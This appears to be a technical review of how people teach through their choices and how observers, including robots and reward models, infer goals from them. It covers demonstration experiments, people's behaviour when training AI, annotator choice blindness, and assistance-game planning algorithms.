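So far, the chooser has lost no points by crossing the grass when it is allowed. Suppose the grass is allowed but wet, so the chooser loses some points by crossing it, and the observer doesn't know this. A literal observer will still take a walk on the grass as proof that it is allowed, and will still give "allowed" a probability of 1/3 after seeing the chooser take the pavement. A pedagogic chooser's decision now depends on why they want to inform the observer.

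The chooser in *Showing versus Doing* aims only to inform the observer. The formula for its choices includes the observer's belief but not the reward, so at α = 1 it takes the grass three times in four, however wet the grass is. Penalties affect its choices only through what the observer expects a literal chooser to do. Ho and colleagues note that when the penalty for extra steps is small, their model predicts loops, in which a demonstrator repeats the moves that best identify the goal. To keep the list of possible paths finite, they capped its length and left out paths that a literal chooser would almost never take.

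A chooser who aims only to inform the observer can also neglect the task. In the version of the lawn example with lapses, the first pedagogic chooser walks on forbidden grass 21% of the time, twice as often as a literal chooser, because the observer still partly believes the truth after seeing this. Subtracting a penalty for each signal, as in the rational speech act model, helps with the wet grass, where a penalty of 1 point lowers the chance of walking on it from 0.75 to 0.52.

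Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, put the task back in by adding a teaching bonus to the reward for each step:

task reward + κ × (observer's belief in the true reward function after the step − belief before it)

κ (kappa) is the number of points the chooser would give up to take the observer from no belief in the truth to certainty. In the lawn example, walking on the grass raises the observer's belief in the truth from 1/2 to 1, while walking on the pavement lowers it to 1/3, so the bonus for the grass is larger by 2/3 × κ. With κ = 3, walking on the grass is worthwhile if it loses the chooser less than 2 points.

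The bonus also limits how many loops the chooser makes. If each loop over a tile is four times as likely when the tile is safe as when it is dangerous, the observer's belief that it is safe rises from 0.5 to 0.80, 0.94 and 0.98 over three loops, with a smaller gain each time. With κ = 10 and a loss of 1 point per loop, the chooser makes only two loops, because the third would add a bonus of only 0.4 points. A chooser who cares only about informing the observer would still favour the third loop.

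Other choosers care about the observer's beliefs only because those beliefs affect what the observer does. Milli and Dragan describe a version of learning from demonstrations in which a person first shows a robot what to do, then the robot acts, and both receive the reward the robot earns. This is an assistance game, a cooperative game in which human and machine share a reward function that only the human knows. Milli and Dragan contrast it with a version that rewards accurate inference directly.

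Suppose the robot will later have to cross the lawn. A shortcut over the grass gains it 1 point if the grass is allowed and loses it 2 points if not, so the robot should take the shortcut only if it is more than two-thirds sure. A literal robot that saw the person on the pavement will stay off the grass, and one that saw the person on the grass will use the shortcut. The demonstration is therefore worth 1 point for every trip the robot will make. The table gives each chooser's chance of walking on the wet grass, using the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 for the last three rows:

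| Chooser | Grass costs 0 | Grass costs 1 | Grass costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only informs, α = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Teaching bonus, κ = 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Values later actions, robot will make five trips | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Values later actions, robot will make no trips | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the information is useless and the chooser behaves exactly like a literal one. The same happens when the robot would act correctly anyway. If the robot initially assigned a 90% probability to the grass being allowed, seeing the person on the pavement would lower that only to 82%, and it would still use the shortcut. A chooser who values later actions would then give up no points to inform the robot, while a chooser with κ = 3 would still give up about half a point.

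Some evidence suggests that people balance information against effort. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to place keys on trays so that a newcomer could tell which door each key opened. Their model of a pragmatic designer weighs how clearly a tray points to the right door against how far the newcomer has to walk. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with people's placements, compared with 0.32 for a model that considers only distance. In one layout, the most convenient tray was equally far from both doors, and a slightly less convenient one was more informative. People divided their choices between the two, as the pragmatic model predicted. The team used the best-fitting parameters, which makes both models' fit look better, and the newcomer had to infer how the doors worked, not what anyone valued. For the 50 people who had to interpret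 the placements, the pragmatic model's advantage over a literal model was much smaller, 0.95 against 0.91.

Observers may not know whether a chooser is teaching. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues describe observers who jointly infer what a person wants and whether the person means to communicate. On the dry lawn, an observer who thinks the walker is equally likely to be literal or pedagogic with α = 1 gives "allowed" a probability of 3/11 after seeing the walker take the pavement, between the literal observer's 1/3 and the pragmatic observer's 1/5. The observer's probability that the walker is teaching rises from 0.5 to 0.6 if the walker takes the grass and falls to 0.45 if the walker takes the pavement.

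## Do people choose with an observer in mind?

An observer who is unsure whether a chooser is teaching needs to know how often people teach. How often they do depends on what they know about the observer and what they could gain from its beliefs. People readily change their behaviour when an experimenter asks them to teach and pays them for the learner's success. People who hear that an AI will train on their choices often change them too, though perhaps not to inform the AI. Researchers know much less about paid annotators, whose comparisons train many reward models.

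### When someone asks people to teach

For each of the two experiments in *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people and assigned each either to do a task or to show it to someone else.

In the first experiment, people moved through a grid with three possible goals. People doing the task earned a bonus for each correct goal they reached. People showing it earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. One of the goals had two equally short routes, up and then right or right and then up. Someone heading for the goal in the lower right corner would also start by going right, so going up first made the intended goal clearer. For two of the goals, Ho and colleagues counted how often people took the clearer route in three tries. People showing the task took it 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for people doing it.

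In the model, the route to a goal matters because literal choosers sometimes reach the wrong goal by mistake. If they never did, reaching a goal would be enough to identify it. Suppose someone heading for the corner ends up at the other goal 2% of the time by going right first and 1% of the time by going up first, while someone who wants that other goal takes each route half the time. When a person reaches the other goal, the observer is then 96% sure they wanted it if they went right first and 98% sure if they went up first. At α = 1, a pedagogic chooser would take the clearer route barely more than half the time. The predicted effect therefore depends heavily on how often the modeller assumes literal choosers make mistakes.

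People may also have wanted their partner to understand where they were going before they arrived. The model predicts no difference between the groups on trips to the corner, but people showing the task swerved more. They averaged 0.83 trips with more than one change of direction, against 0.26 for the other group. Ho and colleagues suggest that swerving signals a direct approach to the corner. They looked for this pattern only after seeing the paths, so it is weaker evidence than the result for the other two goals.

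The second experiment used coloured tiles. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or lost the player 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. People doing the task knew which colours were safe and collected points by reaching the goal. People showing the task had the same information and could win the same points, but they also knew that another person would watch their path and then play on a different grid. Those showing the task also received a bonus for the observer's points.

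People doing the task took efficient routes, while people demonstrating it crossed several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped where two safe colours met. Those demonstrating revisited places 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those doing the task.

The two groups won the same amount of reward on average because looping over safe tiles lost them no points. The experiment is good evidence that people inform an observer when they lose nothing by it, but it cannot show how many points they would give up to do so. In one layout of a key-placing game that Ying and colleagues ran, two trays were equally convenient for the newcomer but one was more informative, and every participant chose that one. Not every participant did so in the layout where the informative tray was slightly less convenient. In a third layout, some participants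 picked the convenient tray, as a literal designer would.

Ho and colleagues also fitted a literal and a pedagogic model to the tile paths. The literal model fitted better for people doing the task, and the pedagogic model fitted better for people showing it. Having more parameters would not by itself explain why the pedagogic model fitted worse for people doing the task. No single signalling strength described everyone's teaching. The best-fitting α was 1 for five of the eight reward functions and 5, 10 and 20 for the other three. People also varied, with some taking more than 25 steps. Milli and Dragan later examined such individual differences in a reanalysis of these data.

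Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes a literal chooser. It estimated the tile values more accurately when it learned from people showing the task. This makes sense because a literal chooser would rarely cross an orange tile if doing so lost them 2 points, so a detour over orange is strong evidence that orange is safe, even to an observer who doesn't know the detour is a lesson. Ho and colleagues left open whether an observer who recognised the teaching would learn more.

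People can also teach through praise and scolding. Suppose a person training a dog to stay on a path gives it praise worth 2 points when it steps back on and scolding worth 1 point when it steps off. A dog that only wanted to collect praise would keep leaving the path, because each round trip would earn it a point. A dog that took the praise to mean "the path is right" would stay on it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues conclude in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) that people give feedback as if the learner will interpret it like the second dog. If so, a machine that adds up a person's praise as though it were the reward function would learn the wrong thing. *Communication in Action* (journal version 2021) makes a similar distinction for demonstrations, between planning to change the world and planning to change what an observer believes.

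### When people learn that an AI is watching

In all those experiments, participants were asked to teach or to help. In a different set, researchers told participants only that an AI would learn from their choices. The participants played the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split some money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people reject offers below about 30% of the total.

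Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. They told about half the participants that their responses would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session. On every round, this group also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI".

The people training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers, which the team defined as $3 or less. Based on the test statistic, the groups differed by about 0.36 standard deviations. They did not differ on the fairer offers, and it made no difference whether an offer came from a person or an AI.

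These people might have been trying to get better offers for themselves later, so Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment with 335 people and added a group whose AI would face only other participants. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the group training an AI for themselves. Both groups differed from the control group by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, more than in the first experiment. This time, both also accepted fewer of the fair offers, mainly the $4 ones.

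Participants gave up little money by rejecting offers. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer had a 1 in 24 chance of costing them 15 cents, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more money at stake.

The extra rejections are also hard for an observer to interpret. Suppose someone accepts $3 offers 60% of the time normally and 40% of the time when an AI is learning from them. With β = 1, a literal observer would infer that accepting is worth 0.41 more than rejecting in the first case and 0.41 less in the second. The second estimate is wrong about how this person normally treats such offers, but it may reflect how they want an AI to treat people. The pragmatic models described so far do not resolve this, because they assume the chooser has a single reward function and wants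 the observer to learn it.

The participants may not have been trying to convey anything. Treiman and colleagues never told them how the AI would learn, so they had to guess what a rejection would teach it. Some may have expected others to train fair AIs for them in return. The groups also differed in the webcam picture, which could have made people feel watched. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), the researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and Kool said participants may not have felt a strong obligation to make AI more ethical.

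People can also keep their changed behaviour after the reason for it is gone. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people modified their responses to train an AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit. The team later invited participants to play again and told them that their responses would not train anything. Those who had trained an AI kept their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit.

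This is hard to reconcile with a chooser who informs the observer only to influence what the observer does later. In the lawn example, such a chooser behaves exactly like a literal one when the robot has no trips left. If the habit explanation is right, telling people that nobody is learning from them may not be enough to make them choose literally. Some returning players may also have doubted this assurance, or wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices.

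Another variation makes deliberate self-interest a less likely explanation. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, had people train an AI responder that would later answer proposals from them or from other participants. People who would later make proposals to this AI could earn the most by accepting low offers, which earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later. Across three experiments, people rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation. However, someone who deliberately wanted to teach the AI to reject unfair offers would also have rejected them, so the result counts against one selfish plan but does not rule out teaching.

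People also have to register that an AI is learning from them. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants choose whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read about how the AI would use their data. Most opted in, and most did not read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

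People chose whether to read the notice, so those who read it may already have cared more about fairness. In a second experiment, a detailed notice and a brief one led to similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour. In the 2023 experiments, the reminder appeared on every round and was hard to miss. A notice that most people skip would probably produce mixed data, because some people would adjust their choices for the AI and the rest would behave as usual. The observer might not know who had adjusted.

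Concern for strangers may also depend on the game. In dictator games, where one player decides how to divide the money, people who knew their choices would train an algorithm became more generous only when the algorithm might later harm them too.

### When people want something from the observer

Users of a music or video service have a practical reason to care what it infers, because they have to live with its recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, compare two kinds of user. A naive user reacts to each item in whatever way is most enjoyable now. A strategic user chooses reactions to maximise

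expected total = U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

where Z is the item that the service recommends at each step, B is the user's reaction and U is the enjoyment that results. Today's reaction affects which items come later. With T = 1 there is no later, and the strategic user behaves like the naive one. This is the chooser from the lawn example who values the robot's later actions, with recommendations in place of trips across the grass.

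A naive user's behaviour should not depend on how they think the algorithm works or on whether they will get recommendations from it. To test this, Cen and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 of them. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. The player picked songs at random, so nothing people did could change what they heard during the sessions.

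Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and the rest believed the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, some participants in each half read that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and some read nothing about how it learned.

People who believed that likes and dislikes mattered most gave 11.7 on average, and those who believed that listening time mattered most gave 6.4. After adjusting for the first session, the first group gave 2.9 more than people who had no information, and the second group gave 3.0 fewer. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who did not, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and clicked the player's other controls 6.9 more times.

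Participants might have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue that this cannot be the main explanation, because the promise of recommendations changed how often people clicked on controls that the instructions never mentioned. Their argument works well for the effect of the promise but is less convincing for the effect of the information, since participants could easily hear "we will pay more attention to your likes" as a request for more likes.

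In theory, the information about likes should have affected people more when they expected recommendations, because they had more to gain from using the button that counts. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no clear sign of this. They suggest that people already believed likes to be the best way to influence an algorithm. Another possibility is that people report in whatever form the observer says it is using, whether or not they expect anything in return. That would be closer to teaching than to planning for better songs. Frequent users of music services did respond more to the promise of recommendations than occasional users, with 4.7 extra likes and dislikes against 1.5, as one would expect if they valued the recommendations more.

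Most of the extra likes may have been honest opinions that people would otherwise have kept to themselves. The evidence for deliberate distortion comes from the survey afterwards, where nearly half the participants described trying to influence algorithms in daily life. Some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too much of them, and others kept several accounts for different moods. But the survey question gave examples of "talking" to an algorithm and "hiding" things from it, which may have encouraged people to remember such occasions.

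Literal and pragmatic observers can both misread a user who hides a preference. Suppose a user would enjoy a cat video by 1 point, but expects that clicking on it will bring ten more cat videos worth 0.2 points each, instead of ten varied videos worth 0.5 each. Clicking gives a total of 3 points and ignoring the video gives 5, so the user ignores it. A literal observer infers that the user probably doesn't like cat videos. A pragmatic observer may be even more confident of this, because it assumes that a user who liked them would have clicked to make that clear. Both are wrong, because the user ignored an enjoyable video to keep the algorithm from overreacting and giving worse recommendations. An observer could do better by modelling the user's beliefs about the algorithm, or by including a taste for variety in the reward function.

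### Paid annotators

By contrast, most annotators who compare a language model's answers will never use the reward model they help to train, and their pay does not usually depend on what it learns. It is hard to tell from their choices whether they intend to communicate anything to it.

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) seems to make elaborate messages unlikely. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some comparisons, a new page showed one answer, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain their choice. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

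This method tests for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with another. Psychologists first demonstrated it with photographs of faces, where 87% of the swaps went unnoticed at the time. In Wu's experiment, participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. Their explanations fell into four groups:

| Explanation after a swap | Share of swaps |
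|---|---|
| Points out that this is not the answer they chose | 9.0% |
| Gives reasons that fit the answer they chose | 34.5% |
| Gives reasons that fit the answer on the page | 21.0% |
| Too vague to fit either answer in particular | 35.5% |

Someone who misses a swap could still have chosen to inform, because the choice comes before the swap. A teacher could pick an answer to make a point and then trust that the page shows that answer. The second row of the table suggests that people often remembered a reason for their choice, since they described the answer they had chosen while looking at the other one. Wu treats this as a form of implicit memory, and 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, if only in the final questionnaire.

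The third row is harder to explain as teaching. Someone who chose an answer to teach the model to be accurate, for example, should have been puzzled to see a less accurate one on the next page. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the phrase "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, this person praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet. The reason this person gave was not what led to the original choice.

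Still, a literal chooser with a strong preference should also have noticed the swap, so the result does not favour literal choice over pedagogic choice. It suggests that many of these preferences were weak or short-lived. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If every pair had the same reward gap, and everyone chose independently by the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, that rate would correspond to a gap of 0.73 and a 67% chance of picking the better answer. But people also differ in what they value, so some of the disagreement is not noise.

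The participants also had little reason to teach, because Wu presented the task as an evaluation of AI responses, and people who are evaluating have no particular learner to inform. Wu notes that professional annotators may differ from these workers, and that real annotation software often keeps both answers on the screen. Annotation systems also record the original choice, and nobody normally swaps it, so a 91% failure to report swaps does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong.

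Wu's other experiments, which trained reward models on comparisons with some labels reversed, suggest what would happen if annotators did choose in order to send a message. With a random 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points. It mattered more which labels were reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. An annotator who wanted to send a message would probably do it on close pairs, where they would give up only a slight preference. No annotator would reverse every close pair, but a developer who checked only overall accuracy might not notice a moderate number of such reversals.

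Other research on annotators is mostly about effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator who treats a comparison carefully with probability η (eta) and otherwise flips a coin:

P(A over B) = η × p + (1 − η) × ½

where p is the chance that the annotator would prefer A after careful thought. If p is 0.73 and η is 0.8, the annotator picks A 68% of the time. The formula has the same shape as Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers, which sets η to 0.9. Here, though, annotators may set η strategically in response to how the company checks and pays them. They are strategic about how hard to work, and the model gives them no interest in what the observer learns.

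*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied a related task, in which annotators corrected labels produced by an AI. They showed a weak tendency to underreport errors to save effort. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors, and extra pay for the top performers made little difference. So attitudes to AI can affect annotation even when the task has a correct answer. But missing an error because you trust the AI is different from choosing an answer to teach it something, and none of this work distinguishes what annotators prefer from what they are trying to communicate.

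No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether paid annotators choose answers in order to inform the model. The ultimatum results suggest that some might, if they understand that an AI will learn from them. But the participants who taught most clearly earned money when the learner succeeded, which annotators rarely do. A direct test could borrow Cen and colleagues' design and give annotators the same pairs of answers but different accounts of what a reward model learns from their choices. It would need some pairs in which choosing the answer people like slightly less would teach the model more, because a literal annotator and a pedagogic one would pick the same answer on most other pairs.

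## Inferring goals from actions while working together

In most of the examples so far, the observer acts only after the chooser has finished, as when a robot draws conclusions after someone crosses a lawn. When a person and a machine work on the same task, the machine has to help while it is still finding out what the person wants. Each of the person's actions both advances the task and gives evidence about the goal. *MindZero* (2026), which tests a helper that infers which coloured blocks a partner wants to put together, notes that a helper that infers the goal late is of limited use, while one that commits early to the wrong goal can do a lot of harm before changing course.

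### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the general form of the assistance game, which is the standard model of this situation. A human and a robot act in a shared environment over a series of steps, and each sees what the other does. After every step both receive the same reward,

r(state, human's action, robot's action; θ)

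where θ (theta) stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, and the robot starts with only a prior over its possible values. A solution is a pair of policies, or rules for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward.

The robot always aims to earn reward for the human, and does not adopt the human's reward function as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think adopting it would be a mistake, because a robot that learned from people's morning behaviour would end up wanting coffee itself. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the game as a form of signalling, with the human as sender and the robot as receiver. Unlike in other signalling games, the receiver tries to maximise the sender's utility.

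This definition doesn't reward teaching or learning directly, but the human has a reason to signal θ because a robot that knows θ earns more reward for both of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a human and a robot who make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

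Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. A literal human makes two staples, worth 1.02. A literal robot concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they are worth only 1.00, but the literal robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 points on their own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. One of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), though a literal human would choose it only when θ is exactly 0.5.

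So the human has a reason to act differently from what the robot's model predicts, even when the robot is a literal observer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do this. They also simulated a robot learning which parts of a map were valuable by watching a demonstration. In their example, a literal demonstrator goes straight to the best spot and stays there, while one who allows for how the robot learns visits both valuable areas. Across 500 random reward functions, demonstrations that allowed for the robot's learning gave it better estimates of the reward function and led it to earn more reward.

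The robot in those simulations was always literal, and it learned best when it expected a moderate amount of noise in the human's behaviour. A robot that expects flawless behaviour does worse because many reward functions lead to the same flawless path, so the human cannot show it which one is right.

### Why exact solutions require planning over beliefs

The robot's best action depends on what it believes about θ and what it expects to learn later, while the human has to consider how each action will change the robot's belief. In general, when two cooperating players see different things, each has to consider everything the other might have seen, which makes planning extremely slow. The assistance game is easier because the robot lacks only θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's current belief about θ.

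This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state. The planner must find a good action for every belief the robot might hold. A belief is one number between 0 and 1 when there are two possible goals, and 99 numbers when there are 100.

The number of options at each step is also a problem, because the planner chooses the robot's action together with a complete rule for the human, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". A human with three actions and six possible recipes has 3⁶ = 729 such rules, and the planner must combine each with every robot action. The plan also works only if both players follow it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human to do so.

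### The pragmatic-pedagogic recursion

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly coordinated human with one who follows the Boltzmann rule:

P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(action; θ, b))

Here b is the robot's current belief, and Q is the total reward the team can expect if the human takes this action and the two continue from there. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to these choice probabilities to get its new belief, b′.

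Q is hard to compute because it depends on itself. An action's value depends on how the robot will help afterwards, which depends on b′, but b′ depends on the choice probabilities, and those depend on Q. Fisac and colleagues deal with this by working backwards from the end of the task. At each step, the planner already has the values of all later steps, and it looks for choice probabilities and a belief update that are consistent with each other.

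The human in this model is pedagogic because Q includes an action's effect on the robot's belief. The robot is pragmatic because it interprets actions using the same probabilities. The human cares about the robot's belief only because it affects what the robot will do, as with the walker on the wet lawn, who values the robot's later trips.

In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a human in a kitchen wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that the goal is salad. Only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn the human waits. A literal robot does not correct its mistake, because it assumes that the human acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. A pragmatic robot observes the same actions but infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make this clear, so it switches to soup.

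With four recipes and a robot that starts with no favourite, the team calculated how often each pair would make the right meal:

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Human never errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal human and robot | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

The advantage is large unless the human is very erratic. But the humans are simulated, and their behavior exactly matches the model their robots use to interpret it. The two pairs also differ in what the human does and in how the robot interprets it, so the table cannot show which difference matters more.

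### A faster update

Planning over beliefs remained slow, and Fisac and colleagues' method could handle only small kitchens. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoided listing rules for the human. A plan for the robot already specifies how it would respond to each human action. Since the human knows θ, the planner can calculate the value of each human action under each possible goal, then either choose the best action for that goal or assign Boltzmann probabilities to all of them. The planner therefore only has to search over the robot's actions.

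Malik and colleagues' method reduces the number of options at each step from |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| to |A_R|, where |A_H| is the number of human actions, |A_R| the number of robot actions and |Θ| the number of possible goals. In a kitchen with two ingredients and three recipes, where each player can prepare either ingredient or do nothing, the old method has 81 options and the new one has 3. Malik and colleagues measured 395 seconds for the old method on this problem and 0.11 seconds for theirs, which is about 3,500 times faster. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while theirs solved problems with up to six in under half a second. They prove that the faster method still finds the optimal policy.

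Its solutions can look odd. If the possible meals are a sandwich and tomato soup, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting wastes a turn, but preparing bread or meat would be ambiguous because both recipes use them. A robot that expects the human to teach it infers from the wait that the human does not want soup.

Malik and colleagues also varied the human's behaviour and the robot's assumptions separately, which helps answer the question that Fisac and colleagues' table leaves open. With three ingredients and four recipes, a pedagogic human who never erred got the right meal every time from a pragmatic robot, and also from a literal robot, provided that the literal robot expected a human who never erred. A literal human who never erred succeeded about 70% of the time with either robot. Nearly all the gain in this cooking task therefore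 came from the human's signals rather than the robot's pragmatic interpretation. Interpretation does matter for the soup that depended on a wait, but the results give no evidence that such cases are common.

To test whether real people signal like this, the researchers ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one pragmatic and one literal. Each human-robot pair had two turns, too few for the human to finish the recipe alone. The pragmatic robot did clearly better than the literal one with five possible recipes, but no better with two, three or four. Each person played each version once, so the result for five recipes is based on only 12 attempts per robot.

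Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot. However, the researchers had told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer", and these labels may have influenced their ratings. Many participants said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, and one described picking ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. These comments suggest that people may signal their goals to a collaborator without much regard for how it learns, although the group was small and most of its members had a technical background.

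### A ceiling on what a literal robot can learn

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) look for games that need no planning over beliefs. They also show that a literal robot can leave the human unable to get what they want.

Their example is a building task. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other, and the human and then the robot each add one more, either at the side or on top. Goal 1 needs both new blocks at the side. Goal 2 needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns the team 1 point and each wrong one loses it 1 point:

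| Human's block | Robot's block | Reward under goal 1 | Reward under goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Let b be the robot's initial probability for goal 1. A literal human who never errs always starts at the side if they want goal 1. If they want goal 2, either placement is fine and they start at the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, a literal robot therefore believes

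P(goal 1 | side) = b / (b + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

At b = ½ the formula gives 2/3, the same as the literal observer's answer in the lawn example. The formula already assumes a flawless human, so the robot cannot become more certain than this by assuming the human is more reliable.

The robot puts its block at the side only if it is more than half sure of goal 1, and 2b / (1 + b) exceeds ½ only when b is above 1/3. Suppose b is 0.2. If the human starts at the side, the robot's belief in goal 1 rises to only 1/3, so it places its block on top and completes goal 2. If the human starts on top, goal 1 is impossible, and the robot completes goal 2 with a block at the side. The human gets goal 2 either way, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, meaning that the human cannot redirect it.

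### How one round of nested reasoning removes the ceiling

A pragmatic robot assumes that the human has thought about how a literal robot would respond. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's model, this imagined robot follows the Boltzmann rule and so sometimes makes mistakes. Take b = 0.2 again and give the imagined robot a β of 1. After a human block at the side, it expects 0.67 points from placing its own block at the side and 1.33 from placing it on top, so it chooses the side with probability 0.34. After a human block on top, it is certain of goal 2 and chooses the side with probability 0.88. The human's two options are then worth:

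| Human's block | Value if they want goal 1 | Value if they want goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A human who wants goal 1 should start at the side. For a human who wants goal 2, the placements are no longer equally good, because starting on top makes the imagined robot certain of the goal and a mistake less likely. If humans always take the better option, a block at the side means that the human wants goal 1. The pragmatic robot is therefore certain of the goal after one block, adds its own block at the side and completes goal 1. This works for any b between 0 and 1.

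The signal depends on a preference of 0.44 points between two placements that are equally good for building goal 2. If the human makes mistakes, the robot has to allow for them. With a human β of 1, the robot's belief in goal 1 after seeing a block at the side would be 0.31, no better than the literal ceiling. At β = 3 it would be 0.53, just enough for the robot to build goal 1, and at β = 5 it would be 0.71.

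The preference also shrinks if the imagined robot is more reliable. A literal robot with b = 0.2 that made no mistakes would complete goal 2 after either placement, so someone who wanted goal 2 would have no reason to prefer the top. If the imagined robot has a β of 10, the preference is about 0.0025 points. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that when b is below 1/3, the human's reliability has to grow exponentially with the imagined robot's for the signal to stay clear. It is hard to believe that a person stacking blocks would act on a difference of 0.0025 points, although such growth is fine for a mathematical limit. People might still arrive at the same convention because it seems natural, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare it to a focal point, an obvious choice that people settle on without discussion.

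### When one round is enough

Their theorem covers games that meet two conditions:

- Each goal has its own signalling action. Among the actions that are best for a human who has thought about the literal robot, none is best for more than one goal.
- Signalling costs nothing. After a signalling action, the team can still earn as much as it would have if the robot had known the goal from the start.

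Under these conditions, one round of nested reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game, however many steps remain. The signal removes all the robot's uncertainty in one step without reducing the reward the team can earn, so the team earns as much as a fully informed team would, and no pair of policies can do better. The block example meets these conditions because the team can still earn the full 2 points whichever goal is signalled.

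The office supplies example does not qualify, because making one item of each kind loses 0.02 points when θ is 0.49. The wet lawn example does not qualify either, because showing that the grass is allowed requires walking through it. A game with more possible goals than human actions also cannot qualify.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, tests the conditions and solves the game at the same time:

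1. For each human action, work out what a literal robot would believe after seeing it and how likely the robot would be to make each response.
2. Use those responses to calculate what the action is worth to a human with each goal.
3. For each goal, list the actions with the highest value. If two goals share an action, stop and report that the game does not qualify.
4. Check that a fully informed team could still earn the maximum after each listed action. If it could not, stop.

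If the game passes, the robot looks up the human's action in the lists to find the goal, then helps with it. The running time is proportional to the product of the number of goals, human actions and robot actions. With 100 goals and 20 actions each for the human and the robot, there are 40,000 combinations. The algorithm also requires the reward a fully informed team would earn, but calculating it is an ordinary planning problem that doesn't involve beliefs.

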